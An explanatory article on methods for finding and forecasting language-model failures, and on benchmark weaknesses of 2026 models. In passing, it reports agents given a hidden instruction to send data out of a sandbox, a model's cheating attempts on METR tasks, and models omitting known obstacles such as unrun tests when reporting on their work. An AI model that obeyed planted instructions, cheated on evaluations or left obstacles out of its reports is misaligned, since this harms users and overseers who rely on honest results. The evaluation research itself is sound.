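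The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a sentence. The scientist receives a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program that contains the instructions, several examples and a scoring rule. It checks the proposal for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject handles it. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it is not interestingly different from them. Otherwise, the subject attempts the task several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

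With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at a cost of about $0.10 each. That total includes tasks GPT-4o could do. Surprisingly, it solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed a much simpler task, which was to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It completed the first two steps but did not replace "dog".

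Lu and colleagues checked the results by showing tasks and answers to people recruited online. These reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were accepted, and 1 is perfect.) Agreement was lower on the tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult.

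The scientist can search anywhere, so it may find one example of a weakness and move on. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to control this with tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Their system, ProbeLLM, starts with benchmark questions that the target model got wrong, then writes new ones in two ways. In a macro step, it looks at typical questions from each topic covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In a micro step, it keeps the topic and changes a detail, such as a name or a quantity.

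Each question becomes a point in a tree, with the questions derived from it as branches. To decide where to go next, the system compares the branches by a score:

score = E/N + β × √(ln M / N)

Here N is the number of times the search has used a branch, E is the number of failures it found there, and M is the number of times it has used the point where the branches start. The first term favours branches that have often led to failures. The second, weighted by β, favours branches the search has rarely tried. The same rule chooses between macro and micro steps.

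Suppose β is 0.5 and the search has reached a branching point 20 times. It has tried a chemistry branch ten times and found six failures, and a law branch twice and found one. Chemistry scores 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87 and law scores 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the search tries law next. If eight more attempts at law find two more failures, law's score drops to 0.59 and the search returns to chemistry, which now scores 0.89.

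ProbeLLM uses only questions that have a definite answer. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 writes the questions, runs Python code or searches the web to establish the correct answers, and judges whether the target model's answers match. Once the search has collected enough failures, the system groups them by both the question and a description of the error. A model names each group from some typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs help show where the failure mode ends.

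One group consisted of database designs. The target had to store books and authors in separate tables, so that an author's name would need changing in only one place. It created the separate tables but also kept an author column in the books table, so a name would still need changing in more than one place.

For each of 12 models, Huang and colleagues ran 100 searches from each of five benchmarks. The models failed between 31 and 90 per cent of the new questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures are much higher than normal error rates because the search is designed to find failures. The system found 10 groups of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 for Llama-3.1-8B. When applied to failures on existing benchmarks, the same grouping method found 4 for each model. Each question cost less than $0.10, so testing one model cost at most about $50.

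Five annotators, four of them doctoral students, checked a sample. They accepted 93.6 per cent of the reference answers as correct and agreed with every verdict of the judge model. The 6.4 per cent error rate in the reference answers matters more for a strong model, because it fails fewer questions and wrong reference answers could account for a larger share of its failures. GPT-5.2 failed 29 per cent of the questions in a later experiment. If a wrong reference answer always counts as a failure for the model, up to about a fifth of those failures could have been correct answers.

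The search rule also tends to miss rare failures, because it directs most of the effort to topics where failures are frequent. Searchers who follow it soon leave a topic on which the model fails once in a thousand questions, but a company that asks the model a million such questions a year would still get about a thousand wrong answers.

### Why no catalogue is complete

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one task or one failure, so they cannot make a complete list of either, as chemists can of the elements. The number of groups they find depends on how they search. The table gives three examples in which that number changed although the models tested stayed the same.

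| Study | What changed | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Saban, 18 models | Weight given to the wording of the tasks, from none to all | 16, 25, 14, 12, 8, 15 |
| Lu and colleagues, tasks for GPT-4o | Scientist: GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 25, 46 |
| Huang and colleagues, failures of GPT-5.2 | Two separate experiments, the second with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the questions | 5, 10 |

ErrorAtlas's 17 categories are no more fundamental, because the instructions to the model that creates them limit their number. Many failures also fit into no group. Huang and colleagues report that, for five models, between 32 and 51 per cent of the cases fell outside every group their method found.

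The choice of scientist affects both what a search finds and how many groups there are. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed more unusual tasks than GPT-4o, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes, and found more than twice as many new tasks for the same subject. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. After 5,000 rounds, about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, so the search was far from complete.

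Every method also relies at some point on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. The judge in Automated Capability Discovery tended to be too generous, which hides failures. For example, in one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view is 7 units high, with a 3-unit triangle on top of a 4-unit square, but the side view is only 5 units high, so the question probably has no correct answer. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and the judge accepted this answer.

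Saban found that a judge model made errors in both directions when assessing agents that had received a hidden instruction to send data out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment). In one version of the attack, the judge marked 73 to 100 per cent of attempts as successful, depending on the agent. The sandbox's records showed that no agent had run a network command; the agents had only described the malicious script or written it out. In another version, the judge marked none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 attempts as successful, although the records showed that network commands had run in 30 per cent of them.

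Deciding why an answer is wrong is harder than deciding whether it is wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions to the model that labelled errors and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. The two labels named different errors in 25 pairs and differed only in scope or specificity in the other 75. A second model checked the assignment of failures to categories and preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen alternative 92 per cent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since the alternative will often be obviously wrong and guessing would give 50 per cent.

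Better judges would not remove all the disagreement, because one answer can go wrong in several ways. Gemini's incomplete list of cubes could count as a missing element, as incomplete reasoning because Gemini never tried 9, or as a mistake in copying out the final answer. In another case, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space, and it answered 166 instead of 48. The analyst decided that the model had used a formula for planes in general position, which did not apply. But that formula gives 130, so if the analyst was right, the model also made a mistake in using it, and the catalogue records only one of the two errors.

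Entries go out of date with each new release. Huang and colleagues ran their search on several generations of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 75 per cent of the questions, in 16 groups, while GPT-5.2 failed 29 per cent, in 5 groups. One of those 5 groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised kind of spectroscopy. Training models on catalogued failures can make the entries out of date sooner. When the researchers trained two models on a mixture of questions the models had failed and questions they had answered correctly, both improved on other error-prone questions without getting worse on general benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from the first 150 to 200 examples.

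### Estimating what a catalogue is missing

Although nobody can list the missing entries, it is sometimes possible to estimate how often they will turn up. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that researchers draw 1,000 failures at random from some source and sort them into types, and that 40 of the failures are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type as

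(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of failures) = 40 / 1,000 = 4 per cent

To see why this works, suppose the researchers set aside one of the 1,000 failures at random. Its type is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 40 whose type occurs once, so the chance of this is exactly 4 per cent. If all the failures come from the same source, the one set aside is no different from the next one drawn, which should therefore be of a new type about 4 per cent of the time.

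If another 20 types had appeared exactly twice, the 95 per cent range for the estimate would be roughly 2.3 to 5.7 per cent. The rule estimates how often new types will appear, but not how many there are. The missing 4 per cent could consist of 40 types that each make up 0.1 per cent of failures, or of 4,000 types that are each a hundred times rarer. The rule also doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do.

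The result also depends on what counts as a type. Even the rarest of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories contains about 49 failures, so none appears only once and the rule gives an estimate of zero. If every differently worded label counted as a type, many would probably appear only once, and the estimate could be very high. These estimates are compatible, because the next failure will almost certainly fit into one of 17 very broad categories but may well have a cause that nobody has described before.

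The failures must also be a random sample. ErrorAtlas roughly meets this condition for its own benchmarks, since it sampled about a tenth of the failures from each one. The rule could therefore be used to predict what the remaining failures would show. The rule does not apply to Automated Capability Discovery or ProbeLLM, because each new question in those searches depends on the results of earlier ones.

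Most importantly, the estimate covers only the sources that were sampled, because the argument for the rule depends on the next failure coming from the same source as the others. If the 1,000 failures all came from written examination questions, the 4 per cent applies only to more examination questions. Suppose that people start using the model to control robots, and that failures in this new use make up a tenth of the total and are all of new types. The share of failures that are of new types would then be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6 per cent, and the researchers could not have predicted this increase from the original sample.

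A new model is a new source in the same sense, even if the questions stay the same. None of these four studies tested GPT-5.6 or a later model, so an estimate based on the failures they recorded would not apply to GPT-5.6 until someone had collected a sample from GPT-5.6 itself.

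## Can a model's failures be predicted before it is tested?

The Good–Turing rule estimates how often new types of failure will appear, but not whether GPT-5.6 will fail at a particular job. Most people would guess that from how hard the job is for a person, which is much less reliable for language models than for colleagues. A colleague who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add two four-digit numbers, but a model's success at the harder task is weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

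### Do models find the same tasks hard as people do?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared people's expectations with the results of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks included adding numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference schedule. For most tasks, the researchers measured difficulty by a simple feature, such as the number of carries in a sum, and used a survey to convert it into the failure rate people would expect.

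People were right, on average, to expect models to give fewer correct answers as tasks got harder. But the models also made mistakes on easy tasks, where people didn't expect them. No LLaMA model got 60 per cent of even the easiest questions correct. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, so many of the mistakes on easy ones remained, though it got nearly all the easy and medium science questions right. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers, starts to use it as a calculator, and then gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92".

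In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. These mistakes were rare enough to be safe only for easy additions and many of the anagrams. The later models also declined to answer less often than the early ones, and gave plausible wrong answers in many of the cases where the early ones had declined.

These models date from 2020 to 2023, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The exam authority publishes the error rate for each question, based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. GPT-5.1 scored 8.8 per cent when it had to answer at once and 93.2 per cent with high reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro went from 37.4 to 99.4 per cent.

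The candidates' error rates explained 27 per cent of the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question when the models answered without extended reasoning, and 18 per cent when they used it. Part of this drop may come from the high scores, since a model that scores 99.4 per cent has missed only two questions, too few to show much of a pattern. But Park and colleagues also found that among models with almost the same score, one failed the questions that candidates found hard, while another solved the hardest questions and made mistakes on easy ones.

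Reasoning effort had a similar effect in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which used contest problems whose difficulty for school students was known. The researchers trained a probe to predict a model's chance of success from its internal activity just before it starts to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, the correlation between predicted difficulty and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

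The probe can itself predict failure, and Lugoloobi and colleagues used such probes to send each problem to a suitable model. On one benchmark, this matched the best single model at up to 70 per cent lower cost. But the predictions got worse as the model reasoned more. On other mathematics problems, the probe ranked a problem the model solved above one it failed 78 per cent of the time when the model reasoned less, but 64 per cent when it reasoned more. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

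There is also evidence that models and people still struggle with the same things. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 puzzles in abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation for some facts. The share of models that solved a puzzle correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. When at least three quarters of the models failed a puzzle, people did no better than chance.

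A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The subject may also matter, because the right answer to an abductive puzzle is usually the one people find plausible, while the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on what people think. The mismatch therefore persisted in the models of 2025, at least in mathematics, and none of these studies tested GPT-5.6. A task's difficulty for people helps predict whether a model will fail, but models can also fail at tasks that people find easy.

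### A formula for the chance of success

Exam designers have long used a formula, from a field called item response theory, that puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 5 has an 88 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 3, a 50 per cent chance at difficulty 5 and a 12 per cent chance at difficulty 7. If a is 2, the chances are 98, 50 and 2 per cent.

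Statisticians normally estimate a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty from the answers, so a question counts as hard if many people or models get it wrong. This method cannot rate a new question that nobody has answered. To predict failure, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on anyone's results.

METR uses the time that a skilled person needs for the task. Each doubling of that time adds one unit of difficulty, and the model's ability becomes its time horizon h. For a task that takes a person time t, the formula becomes

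P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × log₂(h/t)))

METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, records which ones it completes, and finds the values of h and a that best fit the results. The table shows the curve for an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a = 0.6.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
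| 64 hours | 8% |

A model with a four-hour horizon therefore cannot be relied on to complete every four-hour task. The longest tasks it can complete 80 per cent of the time are about 48 minutes long. For 99 per cent, the limit is little more than a minute, provided that the curve is still accurate so far from its middle.

The curve gives the average success rate for tasks of a given length, and the rate on a particular task may be quite different. A 50% success rate at four hours may mean that the model always completes half of the four-hour tasks and never completes the others. Length also leaves out most of what makes a task hard. Checking 500 invoices and finding a subtle error in a proof may both take an afternoon, but they need different skills.

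Predictions are much weaker for tasks longer than any in the test suite. Suppose a suite has 20 one-hour tasks and 20 eight-hour tasks, and a model completes 19 of the first group and 18 of the second. The curve through these two results falls to 50 per cent at about 3,600 hours, which is the model's estimated time horizon. If the model had completed 17 of the eight-hour tasks, the estimate would be about 160 hours. One task changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20 because the model passes nearly everything, so the tester has to guess at what length its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. This is one reason METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol without the cheating attempts was so uncertain.

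More long tasks would narrow the range. Without them, the prediction also assumes that a task of several months differs from a task of several hours only in length. The longer task may require abilities that the suite never tested, such as noticing in the third week that a decision made in the first was wrong.

### Rating what a task demands

Lexin Zhou, who led the study of people's expectations, has since worked on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the single measure of difficulty with 18 scales and rates every question from 0 to 5 or more on each. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved without her knowing may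 rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The other two scales measure how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. Ten easy sums that must all be right are harder than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, following written instructions with examples for each level. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions.

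The researchers then run a model on the rated questions. For each scale, they plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model can also fail a question for reasons unrelated to that scale, such as obscure chemistry in a logic problem. So when they calculate success at level 3 on one scale, they include only questions rated no higher than 3 on every other scale. The 18 abilities together make up the model's profile.

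*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, reports that a small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, so the model should do well, and it scored 90.5 per cent. The hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands about 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3 per cent. It scored 59.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 61.8 per cent on the easy part of OlymMATH, although GPQA demands less reasoning. According to the profiles, this is because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, so the model's GPQA score does not measure reasoning alone.

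To predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. The program takes the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success. They tested it on questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks and whole benchmarks not used in its training. For some of the 15 models, the table shows the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong.

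| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weighted average of all 15 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to capture aspects of difficulty that carry over to unfamiliar material.

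The drop on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models. For o1, the program would put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of very hard questions, which left few examples of o1 failing for the program to learn from. The problem would probably be worse for GPT-5.6, because drawing its curves properly would require many questions above level 5.

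The *Nature* version appeared in April 2026 but covers only the original 15 models, of which o1 is the strongest. In *Scales++* (2025), other researchers use 16 of the scales to choose a small set of benchmark questions, so that testing a model takes less computation. Neither paper shows how well the ratings predict the failures of a 2026 model, or of an agent that uses tools over many hours.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

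Even a good prediction for typical questions does not cover the rare ones that matter most for safety. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 prompts asking for a dangerous recipe, and it refuses every time. By the rule for straight failures, up to 0.3 per cent of such attempts could still succeed. If users later send 100,000 similar prompts, as many as 300 could succeed, so the test provides very little evidence about whether any will.

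Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same 1,000 prompts by calculating, for each one, the probability p that the model will give a certain harmful answer. If the answer is a fixed sentence, a developer can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's successive tokens. The developer can therefore measure a probability of one in a billion without making a billion attempts.

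They then look only at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. Each gets a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory, first developed for problems such as floods, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = b − cψ

The researchers fit b and c to the ten prompts and extend the line to prompts that are rarer than any in the test.

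The line means that the exponent of p should shrink by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach 10^(−4.5), and one in 100,000 about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400. An attacker who found that last prompt and sent it 1,000 times would have about a one in three chance of getting the recipe, even though nothing in the test came near to producing it.

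Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Overestimates are safer than underestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

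Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 per cent of cases.

Like the Good–Turing rule, the method works only if the later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Here one model wrote all the prompts from fixed instructions, and the simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not learn from their failures. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to the billions of requests a popular model receives, but they have not checked that it does.

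A tester could use the same line to forecast a model's first success at a task it seems unable to do, such as a particular kind of exploit, because the mathematics doesn't require the rare event to be harmful. This would be harder than forecasting a fixed sentence, because a working exploit can take many forms and the tester would have to sample complete attempts. The tester can't draw the line if no prompt ever succeeds.

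### Known models and unreleased ones

All these methods need results from the model itself, so they can predict failure on a new task but not for an entirely untested model. They can support a probabilistic forecast, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol, at high effort and with these tools, will fail about 20 per cent of tasks like these." A single task isn't enough to check that forecast, but the model should fail about 40 out of 200 such tasks, and if it failed 80, the forecast would be wrong.

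Predicting an unreleased model's failures also requires guessing its abilities. Forecasters can extend the trend from earlier models, but the pace of improvement changes, and experts' forecasts of benchmark results have recently been too low. Using results from a similar model works better once the new model has some results of its own. Saban predicted the weak areas of models held out of the data fairly well this way, but cites research by others in which such predictions were less accurate for models stronger than those in the data. A new model may also use a new harness or a new way of reasoning, in which case even an accurate trend for the old conditions would not apply.

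The uncertainty makes it hard to predict how a new model will do on tasks near the limit of its ability, but it matters much less for tasks that earlier models already did well. Suppose that the next model's time horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 64 hours, and that a is again 0.6. Its chance of completing a 16-hour task is then between 23 and 77 per cent, a range too wide to be much use for planning. For a 15-minute task, the range is only 92 to 99 per cent.

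## What do GPT-5.6 and later models still fail at?

Any list of current weaknesses needs dates, because a new model can remove an entry within weeks. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly transcribe sheet music, scoring 0.19 on a test with string quartets where 1 is a perfect transcription. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In another test, a model has to retrieve one of eight very similar items from a conversation of 512,000 to a million tokens. Sol scored 73.8 per cent and Astra 96.3 per cent.

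The weaknesses that remained in early December 2026 differ in how strongly they suggest a missing ability. A few problems have no reported success. Much more often, the best models complete some tasks of a given kind and fail others, or get the same task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Some results are possible only at high cost. Users also complain about other weaknesses, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

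### Long computer tasks and business workflows

The table combines scores that OpenAI published in September with newer scores from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work at a command line) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 74.6% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
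| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated two-armed robot) | – | 29.8% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | – |

Business workflows are still a clear weakness, even though the best score on AutomationBench has tripled since GPT-5.6. Carbon, which has the top score, lost 46 per cent of the marks, and Fable 5.2, in second place, lost 49 per cent. The record may already be higher, since thezvi lists AutomationBench among the tests in OpenAI's November graphs for GPT-6.2.

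OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort, from runs in its own research environment or through its developer interface. Its table omits human scores and, for these tests, the number of attempts. Small differences between companies' figures therefore mean little. On Terminal-Bench Science, for example, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6 per cent, while the Hindustan Times gives it 68.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new record on this test, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's figure gives 73.6 per cent, which would not be a record because Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6. Adding them to the Hindustan Times figure gives 77.1, which would beat Mythos 5.2.

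OSWorld 2.0 has two scoring rules that give very different impressions. One of them, partial scoring, gives a model marks for each part of a task it gets right. Astra's partial score of 72.6 per cent could mean that it finished almost three quarters of the tasks and got nowhere with the rest, or that it got almost three quarters of the way through every task and finished none. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

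Strict scoring gives credit only for complete tasks. Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI applications, reports a strict score of 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September model. This score is not directly comparable with Astra's 72.6 because the models, scoring rules and tasks all differ. Anthropic used modified task files, and Fable 5.1 scored zero wherever its safeguards were triggered.

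The strict score is more useful to someone who wants to delegate a whole job. A tax return with one wrong entry may get 95 per cent under partial scoring, but somebody still has to find the error. Strict scores also fall quickly as tasks get longer, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model can score low even if it can do every step.

### The same question five times

Unlike most published scores, those on Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent benchmark show whether a model would fail the same items again. Its questions require figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of them correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

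Astra's average on a single attempt must lie between 62.5 per cent, if it got each of the remaining questions wrong all five times, and 92.5 per cent, if it got each of them wrong just once. If the errors are scattered, a user can ask five times and take the most common answer, which will nearly always be right. If Astra fails the same questions every time, asking again wastes money, and the user needs a better prompt, another tool or a person.

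Human analysts also make mistakes in spreadsheets, but they rarely have to do the same job five times from scratch, so it is hard to say whether a competent person would do better than 62.5 per cent.

### Expert questions and confident guesses

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. Vellum reports that Fable 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent without tools, so tools such as web search added only about four points. Most of Fable 5.1's remaining failures must have causes that looking things up does not fix, such as a hard calculation or a mistake in the answer key.

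The newest models do better on related tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a version called HLE-Diamond. No single person could answer most of the original exam, since a chemist who does well on the chemistry questions will usually fail the ones on ancient languages. A score of 65 per cent shows real limits in Fable 5.1's knowledge and reasoning, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability people have.

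Models are worse at admitting that they don't know. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, Artificial Analysis measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. At max effort, this "hallucination rate" was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The rate is the share of questions a model doesn't know that it answers falsely, not the share of all its answers that are false. If Astra knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions, it would give about 24 false answers and decline the other 16 questions. A model that knew only 30 answers and guessed on 40 per cent of the rest would give 28 false answers. Astra's wide knowledge, second only to Fable 5.2's on this test, partly makes up for its readiness to guess.

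OpenAI reports a much lower figure on its own hallucination benchmark, 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra compared with 12.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark seems instead to measure how often a model makes false statements about its own abilities and tools.

A model may guess because it can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, or because its training rewarded guessing. To test which explanation is right, a tester could announce that each wrong answer loses three points, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. If Astra then declined most of the questions it would have got wrong, it could evidently distinguish them. Many students also guess in exams that have no penalty for wrong answers.

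### Answers that leave things out

A newer model can also be worse than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on its index of coding agents, with both at max effort in OpenAI's Codex harness. Most of the drop came from SWE-Atlas-QnA, a component in which the model answers questions about a codebase. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower on it because it more often left key facts out of its answers.

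OpenAI noticed something similar in its own safety tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might say it has finished a program without mentioning that one of the tests never ran.

Brevity may be the common cause of these omissions. OpenAI advertises both models as needing fewer output tokens, and shorter answers have less room for facts. If brevity is the cause, Sol found the missing facts and should include them when asked for a complete answer. If they are still missing, Sol probably never found them. Users can easily try this when they suspect that an answer about code is incomplete. An unreported obstacle is harder to deal with, because a user who is unaware of it does not know what to ask.

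### Refusals that look like failures

Anthropic's strongest public models sometimes lose marks because a safeguard blocks a question, and testers count blocked questions in different ways. The strict OSWorld scores count them as failures. Artificial Analysis let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the 9 per cent of questions in Humanity's Last Exam that Claude Fable 5 refused, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's final score was 53 per cent, then the highest on record. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the rest of the exam, it supplied about four of the 53 points.

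OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work that gives partial credit. But IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that a fallback model had answered.

The rule does not change the ranking here. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent in September, and OpenAI claims an improvement of 5.2 points, which would put GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.5 and Fable 5.2 at 59.0. Counting the nine missing tasks as zero would lower Fable's score to 54.6, and counting them as perfect would raise it to 62.0. In either case, both models would miss more than a third of the marks.

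### Robots, research and open problems

Language models have become much better at controlling robots within a few months. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent on RoboDojo and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9, which is better than most systems built specially for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent on Ember-0, where the previous best was 20, according to thezvi. It scored 79 on Artificial Analysis's first robotics test. Artificial Analysis says OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the basic tasks in that test, and it is adding harder ones.

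Language models can control robots, but they do so unreliably. This is also one of the few entries where ordinary people would easily beat the models. Anthropic's demonstrations, described by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, include unscrewing a bottle cap, which few adults find difficult.

In research, models that reportedly solve very hard problems still make errors of judgment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Very few people could do either. But Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise with teams of scientists. The model cited papers that had little to do with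 the topic and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. Anthropic still considers it highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis.

These findings are consistent with each other if Mythos is better at solving a problem than at deciding which problems and results matter. But scientists also overrate the novelty of their own ideas. Researchers could test whether Mythos does so more often by giving it and a group of scientists the same proposals and asking which had already been published. "Pervasive" doesn't specify how often the problem occurs, so for now this weakness is poorly tested.

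Famous open problems are the only entries with no reported success, but these failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because no human has solved the problems either. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are only 2 apart, like 11 and 13. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann improved this to 240, and OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had helped bring it down to 186. Neither Astra nor any mathematician had proved the conjecture itself.

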